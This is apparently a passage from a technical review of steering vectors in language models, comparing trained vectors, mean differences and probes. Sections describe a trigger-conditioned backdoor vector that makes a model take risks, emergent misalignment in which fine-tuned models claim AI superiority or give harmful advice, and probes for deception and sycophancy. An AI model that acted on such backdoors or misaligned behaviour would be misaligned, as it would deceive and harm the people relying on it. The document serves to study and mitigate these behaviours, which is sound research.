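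The disagreement between repeated runs of one method may also be specific to the task, because that method agrees quite well with another in the risk experiments. *Interim Research Report*, an earlier write-up of them, gives a cosine of about 0.5 between the directly trained vector and the adapter's vector, some 30 times the standard deviation for random vectors of this width. By the formula above, if the two methods' errors are independent, r_A r_B must be at least 0.25 on this task, so the cosine between runs of either method must also be at least 0.25.

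The backdoor task suggests why a trained vector need not resemble the concept it produces. Wang, Engels and colleagues added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, yet the model took risks only when the trigger was present, with nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the training task. They suspect that the trigger's activations already contain something that promotes risky answers, and that the vector makes the last token attend to it. To test this, they replaced the last token's attention queries with those of the unsteered model in every layer from the steered one onwards, and the trigger stopped working. Such a vector would depend on what the attention heads respond to, and it could be far from the difference between activations on risky and safe text. If several heads could attend to the trigger in this way, vectors trained from different seeds might also use different heads.

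### Changing the tokens, the objective or the examples

Seeds are not the only choice that can change a trained vector. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors that make a model work a given concept into its answers, such as terms from biochemistry in a reply about Christmas colours. They covered 500 concepts in each of two Gemma 2 models and 100 in Qwen2.5-32B, with 72 training examples per concept. They varied two things:

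- Full-sequence vectors act on every token of the prompt and the answer, while prompt-only vectors act on just the first two and last two tokens of the prompt.
- One training objective makes the answer containing the concept more probable. The other is a preference objective, which also uses a neutral answer to the same prompt and rewards the model for favouring the answer with the concept.

Changing the tokens affected the vectors much more than changing the objective did. Vectors from different objectives were fairly similar, with cosines above 0.50, but full-sequence and prompt-only vectors had cosines below 0.25 whichever objective the researchers used. None of these cosines was negative, so the vectors still share a small component.

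Prompt-only and full-sequence vectors worked about equally well. With the simpler objective, prompt-only vectors scored 0.76, 0.86 and 1.05 out of 2 in the three models, and full-sequence vectors scored 0.74, 0.82 and 0.92. The difference in direction is unsurprising, because the gradient for a bias vector sums over the tokens where the vector is added, and for a prompt-only vector that sum leaves out every answer token. Adding a vector at an answer token can change the next word directly, but adding it at an early prompt token can change the answer only if later tokens attend to that token.

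In the eleven-task comparison by Hsu and colleagues, the probes used only the last token of the prompt, while the adapters acted on every token. If moving a trained vector from all tokens to four of them brings the cosine below 0.25, this difference in tokens could account for much of the angle between a probe and an adapter.

Bao and colleagues used a single seed, so we don't know how similar two vectors trained from different seeds would be with the same tokens and objective. If the shared seed also gave vectors for different objectives the same random start, it could have inflated the cosines between them. This would add at most 2.8²/10², or about 0.08, to the cosines for prompt-only vectors, which started at a length of about 2.8 and finished at 10 or more. It could add more for full-sequence vectors because they mostly stayed shorter than 10, particularly in Gemma 2 9B, where they also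 started at 2.8.

All these cosines moved towards zero as the models got larger. The chance level also falls with width, but by far too little to explain this. One possible explanation is that larger models have more directions that produce the same behaviour. That would fit Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that larger Qwen models support larger cones of refusal directions.

The number of training examples probably matters too. In Gemma 2 2B, prompt-only vectors trained on three examples still had some effect, scoring 0.44, compared with up to 0.70 for vectors trained on all 72. Dunefsky and Cohan trained vectors on a single example, which leaves thousands of coordinates almost unconstrained, so vectors trained on different examples of the same behaviour could easily point in different directions. When a single-example vector has a low cosine with a mean difference, the obvious control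 is to compare it with a second vector trained on another example.

### Mean differences from different samples

Subtracting averages involves no random seed. The same activations always give the same mean difference, so what varies is the choice of examples.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how closely steering vectors computed from fewer answer pairs match one computed from 500, for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, he compared the 500-pair reference vector with the mean differences of smaller random subsets of the same pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

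These figures overstate how well two independent samples would agree, because the reference includes the subset. Suppose each pair's activation difference is the true mean plus independent noise, and let k be the squared length of the noise divided by that of the mean. The expected cosine between n pairs and the 500 that contain them is then about

√((1 + k/500) / (1 + k/n))

A cosine of 0.9 at n = 100 gives k ≈ 31, so the directions from two separate samples of 100 pairs would have a cosine of 1/(1 + k/100) ≈ 0.76. That is high compared with trained vectors, but well below 1.

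With this much noise, the difference from a single pair has a cosine of about 0.18 with the true mean, and the differences from two pairs have a cosine of about 0.03 with each other. A mean difference can therefore be quite stable even though the individual differences are almost perpendicular.

Braun found that how closely individual differences align with their mean varies a lot between behaviours and predicts how well steering works. In the six behaviours easiest to steer, the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and steering moved 10% to 23% of answers the wrong way. In the six hardest, many differences were nearly perpendicular to the mean, and steering moved about half of the answers the wrong way. For these harder behaviours, a low cosine between the mean difference and a trained vector may only mean that there was no consistent difference to find.

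Changing the form of the prompts had a larger effect than changing the sample. Braun tried seven forms, which used different combinations of an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and an answer already filled in. The vectors for one behaviour had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 across the forms, yet no form steered consistently better than the others. Sampling noise can't explain the low values. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were usually enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector, but the three forms without a filled-in answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with each other. Each form's vector may be repeatable partly because similarly worded instructions or examples precede every question about a given behaviour.

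Said and colleagues used a stricter test with no overlap between samples. They collected pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba, and used ten topics to choose a layer. They then randomly split the other 15 topics into two groups of about 30 pairs each, computed a mean difference from each group, and measured the cosine between the two. They averaged this cosine over 100 random splits.

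In four models, directions computed from last-token activations had cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. The lowest value came from a small Gemma 4 model, in which a probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of new Yoruba messages correctly. A model's activations can therefore contain usable information about sentiment even when 30 pairs are too few to determine the sentiment direction.

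High agreement doesn't guarantee that the vector represents the intended behaviour. In one setting, the vectors from the two groups of Yoruba topics had a cosine of 0.94, but the sentiment direction at that layer had a cosine of 0.997 with a sentence-length direction. Said and colleagues therefore excluded layers where the sentiment and sentence-length directions overlapped too much.

They also used the attenuation reference, the cosine expected between two samples of the same underlying direction, to compare messages by native writers with translations from English. In the small Gemma model, the Yoruba directions from native and human-translated messages had a cosine of 0.06. The reference was 0.08, so the low cosine is little evidence that the directions differ. In a larger model, the Hausa directions from native and machine-translated messages had a cosine of 0.58 against a reference of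 0.82, and the gap was larger than the estimated uncertainty. The Hausa result is therefore better evidence of a real difference, even though its cosine is higher.

### Probes trained on the same or different data

Said and colleagues repeated the test with logistic-regression probes, using the same layers and the same kind of split. The table gives the cosine between the directions from the two halves, first for mean differences and then for probe weights.

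| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.86 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.11 / −0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.61 / 0.15 | 0.22 / 0.12 |
| AfroLlama | 0.74 / 0.48 | 0.59 / 0.33 | 0.37 / 0.13 |

The probe weights are less repeatable than the mean differences in every case. The comparison somewhat favours the mean differences, because the researchers chose the layers where these agreed best. But in theory the probe weights should also be less repeatable, because the Σ⁻¹ in the formula for the best probe amplifies sampling errors.

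We can't expect a probe and a mean difference computed from separate samples to agree closely. For Hausa in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the reference value is √(0.61 × 0.15), or 0.30. Probes and mean differences computed from the same sample often agree far better, as in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) likewise reports an average cosine of 0.85 between the two for reasoning and memorisation.

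*Beyond Fixed Directions* treats its result as agreement between independent estimators, and considers that agreement stronger evidence of a real structure than the accuracy of either estimator. The estimators use different procedures but the same activations, so any chance pattern in the sample affects both. A penalty on the probe's weights may also increase the agreement. The comparison would be more convincing if each estimator used a separate sample.

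*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared five probe directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of three behaviours: deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Two of the directions were mean differences and three came from logistic regression. Each used the last token, an average over tokens, or a weighted average with learned weights.

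Bajwa and Poesio computed all the pairwise cosines and interpreted values well below 1 as "genuinely different directions". The results for Hausa and Yoruba show that this is too strict, because two directions from the same method can have a cosine well below 1 when only the sample changes. Bajwa and Poesio also trained the probe with learned token weights three times, using different seeds, but averaged the three directions before computing any cosines. The cosines between the three would have shown how much of the disagreement comes from training alone.

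Their steering results show that such directions can have very different effects. For deception, the mean difference and the logistic-regression probe that averaged over tokens both separated honest from deceptive transcripts perfectly on held-out data. The researchers then added each direction to honest transcripts and asked the model whether the assistant was being deceptive. At the highest strength, the mean difference moved the model's answer by 1.53 times the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, while the probe direction moved it by 0.13 times that gap.

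Some of this difference probably comes from how they set the steering strength. They scaled each direction so that one unit moves the average honest activation to the average deceptive one, but only the mean difference δ can do this exactly. Any other direction w can close the gap only along its own line, which takes a push of length ‖δ‖ cos(w, δ). A probe whose cosine with δ is 0.3 therefore gets a push only 0.3 times as long as δ, which weakens its steering even if its direction is just as effective per unit of length.

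The ordinary cosine may also exaggerate how much probes disagree. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared truth probes from different kinds of data using a cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w, w′) = wᵀΣw′ / √(wᵀΣw × w′ᵀΣw′)

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same activations. It explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one domain worked in another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%, and in some conditions as little as 1%. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100, so two probes can differ in thousands of coordinates that hardly affect their scores. The weighted cosine is the better measure of whether two probes detect the same thing, though it doesn't show whether they would steer in the same way.

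### What to compare a cosine with

A researcher should compare the cosine between two methods' directions with √(r_A r_B) as well as with zero, where r_A and r_B measure how closely each method's directions agree across reruns. To estimate them, the researcher would rerun each method with a new seed and a new sample of examples while keeping the layer, tokens and objective fixed. Changing those too would mix noise within a method with real differences between set-ups.

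Agreement can exceed the reference when the errors in the two directions are not independent. Said and colleagues translated native messages into English and back, and the resulting directions agreed with the native ones more closely than the reference in all 15 comparisons, because both sets of messages came from the same sentences. Using separate examples for the two methods would avoid this.

The published cosines from Nguyen and colleagues' hint experiments allow a rough estimate of the reference. In Gemma-3 12B, the two trained vectors had a cosine of 0.43 and the two mean differences had a cosine of 0.80, which gives a reference of 0.59. In Gemma-3 4B the reference is 0.32. The cosines between trained vectors and mean differences were at most 0.03 in both models. The vectors within each pair differ because of their texts as well as chance, and a shared random start could have inflated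 the 0.43. But noise alone could explain a cosine of 0.03 in the larger model only if vectors from repeated training runs had a cosine of about 0.001 with each other. The near-perpendicular result in that model therefore probably reflects a real difference between the vectors rather than unstable training.

The eleven-task comparison is harder to judge. Hsu and colleagues trained two kinds of adapter on identical data, and the directions from the two kinds had cosines of 0.01 to 0.19 with each other. If the typical cosine is 0.1 between repeated adapter runs and 0.5 between repeated probe runs, the reference is 0.22. The observed cosines between adapters and probes, 0.01 to 0.05, are lower than that, but the 0.1 and 0.5 are guesses, which a few more training runs could replace with measurements.

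Few papers report such a reference, probably because most were designed to measure how well steering works. Bao and colleagues justify using a single seed by saying that training on 500 concepts takes a lot of compute and that averaging over so many smooths out the randomness. That is reasonable for an average score, but the average can't show whether retraining would produce the same vector for any one concept. Compute is hardly an obstacle for mean differences and probes, because the activations are already stored and can be split in half to repeat the calculation without running the model again.

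## Intervention tests on an emergently misaligned model

The cosine similarity between two vectors can't show whether the part they share contributes to the behaviour. A researcher can test this by removing one vector's direction from the other and checking whether the behaviour weakens. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data becomes harmful in general.

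Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when models they had trained to write insecure code began to produce claims that AI is superior to humans and that women are inferior to men. In open models, training on insecure code produces the effect only weakly. After this training, 6% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers were misaligned and 33% were incoherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) generated three better datasets, which pair ordinary questions with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Models trained on these datasets gave up to 40% misaligned answers and were coherent 99% of the time.

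### The adapter and the mean differences

Turner and colleagues found that a single rank-one adapter is enough to make a model emergently misaligned. They placed it on the last MLP matrix of layer 24 in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, where its output direction b is added directly to the residual stream. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. With the adapter, 9.5% of answers were misaligned after training on sports advice, 16% after medical advice and 21.5% after financial advice.

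Soligo and colleagues computed mean-difference vectors between misaligned and aligned answers at every layer, averaging over all answer tokens. They did this in two versions of Qwen2.5-14B, both trained on bad medical advice:

- One version has 336 rank-32 adapters, covering every weight matrix in every layer, and gives misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. The researchers used its vectors to steer the original chat model.
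- The other has nine rank-one adapters in nine different layers and gives misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. The researchers used its vectors in removal tests.

Adding the mean-difference vector from the 336-adapter model to the chat model at any single layer from 12 to 31 caused misalignment, in up to 50% of answers. So the adapter and the mean difference can each produce the behaviour, even though the cosine similarity between their directions at the same layer is only 0.04.

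Soligo and colleagues don't specify which model supplied the mean difference that they compared with b, and this affects how to interpret the 0.04. If they computed it in the single-adapter model, b can contribute to it directly, which would automatically produce some overlap. If it came from one of the other two models, b did not contribute to it, and an overlap above the chance level is better evidence that the two directions have something in common.

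### Removing the mean-difference direction

Soligo and colleagues removed the mean-difference direction from the single-adapter model in three ways. The drops must be relative to the starting rate, because that rate was at most 21.5%. The last column shows the rate that would remain if the adapter was the medical one, which started at 16%.

| Place of removal | Drop in misalignment | Remaining rate, from 16% |
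|---|---|---|
| adapter's output direction b | 30% | 11.2% |
| residual stream at layer 24 | 76% | 3.8% |
| residual stream at all layers | 98% | 0.3% |

The paper concludes that b and the mean difference share a relevant direction, but the mean difference contains only part of what makes b effective. The 30% drop supports this conclusion. The adapter's location makes the 76% drop less informative about b than it looks.

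On a given text, the adapter only adds (aᵀx) b to h₀, the chat model's own activation after layer 24. Let m be the mean difference scaled to length 1, and let b′ = b − (mᵀb) m be what is left of b after the removal. The first two tests change the activation to

h₀ + (aᵀx) b′ and h₀ − (mᵀh₀) m + (aᵀx) b′

The only difference is the term (mᵀh₀) m, which comes from the chat model, not the adapter. Removing it must account for the whole gap between 30% and 76%.

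This could work through the text of the answer. Once the model has written something harmful, the chat model's lower layers process those words, and their activations probably move along m, because m comes from activations on harmful answers. Later layers may then produce more harmful text. Removing m from the residual stream would break this loop whatever direction the adapter used to start it. One could test this by removing only the (mᵀh₀) m term and leaving b intact. If the two effects multiply, misalignment should fall by about 66%.

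Removing m at every layer also removes whatever later layers add along it. The reduction grows from 76% to 98%, as one would expect if those layers partly rebuild the direction. Wollschläger and colleagues saw a similar effect with refusal, where removing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers.

### Why such a small component could matter

Soligo and colleagues removed a component with only 4% of b's length, leaving a vector that has a cosine of 0.999 with the original. It would be surprising if such a small change removed 30% of the misalignment.

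m may be far more potent than b. If misalignment were proportional to the push, 4% of the length would have to produce 30% of the effect, making m 7.5 times as effective as b per unit of length. This is easy to check by steering the chat model with both vectors at a range of lengths. If m is more potent, it should need a much shorter push than b to produce the same amount of misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers may also rise steeply with the push. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise in proportion to the push, and that the chat model without an adapter gives such answers 0.1% of the time. Weakening the push by only 8% would then lower the rate from 16% to 11.2%. The mean difference would still have to be about twice as potent as b, but that is much less than 7.5 times.

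Sampling error is another possible explanation. Soligo and colleagues give no sample size or confidence interval for the drop. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues re-ran the rank-one set-up with 50 answers to each of the eight questions, 400 in total. With 400 answers, the 95% interval for a fall from 16% to 11.2% would run from no drop to a relative drop of about 51%. The interval for the 76% drop would be 59% to 86%. Sampling error could then account for most of the drop for b, but not for the residual-stream drop. Using a different set of questions would add further uncertainty.

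Misalignment rates can move by about five points without a meaningful intervention. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) replaced the outputs of a few randomly chosen attention heads in three misaligned models with those of the original model. They measured the starting rates on 144 answers per model. The misalignment rate fell from 38.9% to 33.5% in the medical model and rose from 50.7% to 55.3% in the financial one. These changes are about as large as a fall from 16% to 11.2%.

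The experiment still needs a control that subtracts from b a random vector 4% as long as b. Projecting a random direction out of b would be too weak a control, because the part removed would be only about 1% as long as b on average. If misalignment doesn't fall after the matched subtraction, and a few thousand answers confirm the 30% figure, then the tiny overlap between b and m does matter.

### A shared direction plus unrelated parts

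Soligo and colleagues offer two explanations for the low cosine. The first is that both vectors contain the relevant direction along with a lot of noise. Suppose both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with a common direction c:

b = 0.2 c + 0.98 u
m = 0.2 c + 0.98 v

If u and v are perpendicular to c and to each other, the cosine between b and m is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is the observed value. Each vector could work entirely through c, even though c makes up only 4% of its squared length. The unrelated parts might not interfere much. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that random additions to a steering vector mostly cause diffuse changes in the output that don't push any trait in a consistent direction.

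The same numbers don't explain the 30% drop, however. Removing m from b leaves

b′ = b − 0.04 m

The component along c falls from 0.2 to 0.192, only 4%. If b has cosine β with c and m has cosine μ with c, then the cosine between b and m is βμ, and removing m weakens b's push along c by a fraction μ². A 30% reduction requires μ to be 0.55 and β to be 0.07. With the steep response described above, the push has to weaken by 8%, so μ is 0.28 and β is 0.14. In both cases the mean difference lies closer to the shared direction than the adapter does.

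Calling v "noise" is also misleading, because mean differences for misalignment are quite repeatable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports an average cosine of 0.77 between the vectors from medical and financial advice in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Soligo and colleagues filtered answers by topic to compute separate vectors for sexist, medical and financial misalignment, and these had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general vector. If v were independent noise each time, two mean differences would have a cosine of only μ², which is at most 0.3 for the values above. Most of v is probably something systematic about misaligned answers, such as their tone or length, that the mean difference includes but the adapter doesn't need.

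Less is known about u, the adapter's unrelated part. The best evidence comes from bias vectors in a related model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes four vectors, each trained on one example of a different kind of malicious code. Their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, with a median of 0.27. If the vectors share one direction and are otherwise unrelated, each has a cosine of about 0.52 with that direction. Averaging them should then cancel much of what they don't share. In a quick check, the averaged vector still caused misalignment.

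The overlap between the vectors extends beyond malicious code. The first four were trained on examples from the same web-server task, but a fifth, trained to make the model answer "Killing all humans" to a question about having fun, had cosines of 0.08 to 0.11 with them. These cosines are small but at least five times the standard deviation for random vectors.

The averaging test would work for the adapter too. If u is independent noise and both vectors have a cosine of 0.2 with c, averaging the output directions of 25 separately trained adapters, after matching their signs, would raise the cosine with m from 0.04 to about 0.14. If the cosine stays at 0.04, u is a systematic part of what training finds. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* provides some evidence for this, reporting relatively high cosines between the weight changes from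 different harmful datasets. However, adapters that start from the same random input directions could look similar for that reason alone.

### Convergence in later layers

The second explanation is that b and m differ at layer 24 but have similar effects in later layers. Soligo and colleagues steered the model with each vector and measured the downstream shift. The cosine similarity between the two shifts reached 0.42, much higher than for random vectors.

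This is a tenfold increase on 0.04, but the two shifts are still 65 degrees apart, and only about 18% of one shift's squared length lies along the other. Other trained vectors have produced much more similar shifts. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a separate bias vector for maths reasoning at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured the average shift each vector caused at the final layer. The pairwise cosines between these shifts were at least 0.75, except for the shift from the last layer's own vector, which had a cosine of about 0.21 with the others. But all of those vectors had the same training objective, so their similarity is a demanding standard for comparing an adapter with a vector computed by subtraction.

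The cosine of 0.42 between the total shifts may understate how similarly the later layers respond to b and m. The residual stream carries the injected vector forward, so each shift contains b or m plus whatever the later layers added in response. b and m are almost perpendicular. If they make up half of each shift's squared length, the added parts must have a cosine of about 0.8 to produce the total of 0.42, ignoring cross-terms. Subtracting the injected vectors before taking the cosine would isolate the later layers' responses.

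Two vectors that cause the same behaviour must converge to some extent. The model's output depends on its final activations, so if both vectors make the same harmful words more likely, their shifts near the output have to share some component. A high cosine a few layers after the injection would therefore be more informative than one near the end, but Soligo and colleagues don't specify the layer. Random vectors are a weak baseline because most of them change the behaviour very little. A stricter test would compare the misalignment vector with an equally strong vector for an unrelated behaviour, such as writing formally. If the shifts from these two vectors also had a cosine of 0.4, the convergence would have little to do with misalignment.

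Soligo and colleagues attribute the convergence to non-linearities in the later layers. A linear mechanism would be enough. Take the two vectors with a cosine of 0.2 to a common direction c, and suppose the later layers amplify c by a factor k relative to everything else. The cosine becomes

0.04 k² / (0.04 k² + 0.96)

This equals 0.42 when k is about 4.2. A 30% drop needs cosines of 0.07 and 0.55, which require a k of about 6.5. One shared direction that later layers amplify could therefore explain the low cosine at layer 24, the higher cosine downstream and the drop from removing m. Both explanations can be true, and we can't use the 0.42 to tell them apart.

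The convergence is evidence against the idea that b and m cause misalignment through completely separate routes. It doesn't imply that any perpendicular vector would work. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither matched the original's performance.

### Transfer to other fine-tuned models

The layer-24 mean difference from the nine-adapter medical model can also be used to reduce misalignment in models with different training. When Soligo and colleagues removed it from all layers of a model with 336 adapters trained on extreme-sports advice, misalignment fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. They take this as strong evidence that different fine-tuned models represent misalignment in a common way.

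The test shows that both models need activations along this direction to give misaligned answers. As in the single-adapter model, removing the direction also affects activations that don't come from fine-tuning, so the test doesn't show that both adapters write along m. A single-adapter model whose b is nearly perpendicular to m would pass the same test.

Transfer also has limits. Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%. Format seems to matter as well as topic. When *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rewrote the medical dataset as code with the same content, the resulting direction in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from the original dataset. The direction may transfer between the sports and medical datasets partly because both are collections of advice.

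*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) tested a more distant transfer in Qwen2.5-32B by adding a misalignment direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random vectors of the same length. The direction therefore has a real but small effect, and more than a third of the 2.83% could come from adding any vector of that length. Removing a model's own direction reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%, whereas removal nearly eliminated misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B.

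Haseeb and Tahir looked for the components that produce the misalignment direction. In versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on medical, financial and sports advice, they ranked 368 attention heads by how much each one moved the original model's activations towards that direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial advice and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports advice. In every model, this reduced misalignment more than replacing any of ten random sets of heads.

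The agreement may be somewhat inflated, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same answers by the medical model. But the drops were measured on newly generated answers, so the shared heads do contribute to the behaviour. A shared route through particular heads would help explain how vectors that differ at one layer can have related effects later.

### What nine adapters learn together

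A single adapter must produce all its effects through one output direction, but nine adapters can each specialize in different effects. Soligo and colleagues investigated whether those in the nine-adapter model do. At each token, an adapter's multiplier aᵀx measures how active it is. The researchers sorted answers into four groups, by whether they were about medicine and whether they were misaligned, and trained logistic regressions to distinguish the groups using the nine multipliers.

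Accuracy was modest, at 60% to 69%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The regression weights were more informative than the accuracy after the researchers restricted the data to the tokens where fine-tuning had changed the output most. Six adapters, in layers 15, 16, 17, 22, 28 and 29, helped separate misaligned from aligned answers outside medicine. Two other adapters, in layers 21 and 23, separated medical misalignment from other misalignment.

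They then steered with the adapters in each group:

| Adapters | Misaligned answers | Medical content |
|---|---|---|
| six general | 52% | no misaligned answers about medicine |
| two medical | 75% | 7.7% of answers misaligned and about medicine |
| two medical, minus six general | 13% | 30% of answers about medicine |

None of the questions mention medicine, and about 1% of answers do without steering, so the last row is good evidence that the two medical adapters write something specific to medicine.

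The label "medical" fits these adapters only loosely. Used alone, they caused more misalignment than the six general adapters, and about nine in ten of those misaligned answers had nothing to do with medicine. Their output directions seem to push the model towards medicine and also strongly towards misalignment in general. The regressions can't show this mixture because they use aᵀx, which reflects when an adapter is active and not its output direction.

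An output direction from a model with several adapters may therefore have a low cosine with the mean difference only because it contributes to a different part of the model's behaviour. Comparing m with each of the nine output directions would show whether the six general ones are closer to it. The single adapter avoids this problem, but its b has to combine any medical and general components in one vector, and the medical component would lower its cosine with a general misalignment direction.

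### General and narrow solutions

Training on bad medical advice could in principle teach a model only to give bad medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, ICLR 2026) examines why training tends to produce general misalignment instead. An earlier forum post by the same researchers, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes the experiments in more detail.

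Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't produce the narrow solution. The model still became generally misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with much less than that it hardly learned to give bad medical advice. Training succeeded when the loss included a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the chat model on questions from other fields. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

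They trained a general and a narrow version of three add-ons at layer 24: a bias vector, a rank-one adapter and a rank-32 adapter. They then compared the versions in three ways:

- Efficiency is how low the loss on the medical data gets for a given size of the trained parameters. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller size.
- Robustness is how slowly the loss rises when one replaces x with √(1 − ε²) x + ε y, where x is the trained vector or matrix and y is perpendicular noise. The general solution deteriorated more slowly.
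- Stability is whether a solution persists when training continues without the penalty. The narrow vectors and adapters turned back towards general misalignment.

The paper adds that the general direction has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining data.

The general solution has a lower loss partly because its training minimised only this loss, while the narrow solution also had to satisfy the penalty. The reversion to general misalignment, which occurred in both the bias vector and the adapters, is more informative because training could instead have moved to another direction that improves the fit on medical questions without changing other answers.

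In a comment on the post, one of the researchers suggests why a general solution might fit even the medical data better than a narrow one. A narrow solution has to recognise medical questions, and rare failures to do so can add a lot to the loss. If it gives the target word a probability of 0.95 in 95% of cases and 0.001 in the rest, its average loss is 0.39. A general solution that always gives the word a probability of 0.75 has a loss of 0.29, although its average probability is lower. The researchers haven't tested this, and another commenter doubted that a model would often fail to recognise a medical question.

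Training on one dataset can produce two quite different directions, depending on a term in the loss, which is the important result for the comparison with extracted vectors. The mean difference between misaligned and aligned answers to general questions is a natural counterpart to the general solution, but there is no reason to expect it to match the narrow one. Comparing this mean difference with both bias vectors would show whether the angle between the extracted and trained directions changes when the medical specialisation is removed or added.

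The researchers also report that the general solution changes the model's output distribution about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions. They suggest that misalignment may lie along a direction with an unusually large downstream effect. This would be consistent with a small component of b causing much of the misaligned behaviour. Their analysis of the bias vectors' training paths is also consistent with this, because three principal components captured 79% of the variance but were not enough to reproduce the misaligned behaviour.

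Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent training from using the general direction by steering against it while they fine-tuned all the weights on bad medical advice. Misalignment increased from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B, while steering along random directions didn't increase it. They conclude that for openly harmful data the direction is only part of a distributed solution. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to counteract the steering and kept doing so after the steering stopped.

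## Activation shifts caused by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes more than the vector an adapter writes, because every later layer responds to that vector. To measure the total effect, one can run the same text through the original and fine-tuned models and subtract the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's. This difference, called the activation shift, can line up with a contrastive direction even when the written vector doesn't. Soligo and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect, in which two vectors with a cosine of 0.04 caused downstream shifts with a cosine of 0.42.

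### How small overlaps can add up

The residual stream is a running sum, so the shift after a given layer is

Δ = (vectors that the adapters have written so far) + (changes in what the original components write)

If the only adapter is in that layer, the second term is zero and Δ is parallel to the adapter's output direction b. With adapters in many layers, Δ can point in a direction that differs from all of theirs. Suppose 20 adapters each write a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.1 to a contrastive vector v, and the vectors are otherwise unrelated. Their components along v add up to 2. The unrelated parts are nearly perpendicular to each other, so their sum has length √(20 × 0.99), or about 4.4. The total has a cosine of 0.41 with v.

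The small overlaps add up only if they have the same sign. Hsu and colleagues reported absolute cosines for b alone, and which way an adapter pushes also depends on the sign of its multiplier aᵀx, so we can't tell from their results whether the overlaps add up or cancel.

### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

The clearest evidence of alignment comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. A teacher model with a system prompt to love cats writes lists of numbers. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without that prompt, trains on the numbers and then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

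Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained rank-8 adapters on 10,000 such lists in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3 4B. They compared two vectors, both measured on the number prompts:

- The teacher vector is a mean difference in the original model, between its activations with the cat-loving system prompt and with a neutral one.
- The student vector is the activation shift that training caused, with the neutral prompt in both models.

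The cosine between the teacher vector and the shift, averaged over layers, rose steadily during training and became high for all the traits. For a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine stayed at about 0.1. That is six times the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors of Qwen's width, so training on neutral numbers probably also moves activations slightly along these vectors.

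The shift contributes to the behaviour as well. When Blank and colleagues added the student vector to the original model, it expressed the trait much more often. Replacing the student's component along this vector with the original model's removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. In Qwen, though, neither test accounted for the whole effect of training.

The teacher vector comes entirely from the original model, so training can't have affected it. But this set-up favours agreement in another way, because steering the teacher with that vector produced the training data. A dataset of bad medical advice written by a different model isn't generated with such a vector. Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, and the students' activations still shifted much as the teachers' had. A student can therefore learn a direction from its teacher even if that direction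 represents nothing meaningful.

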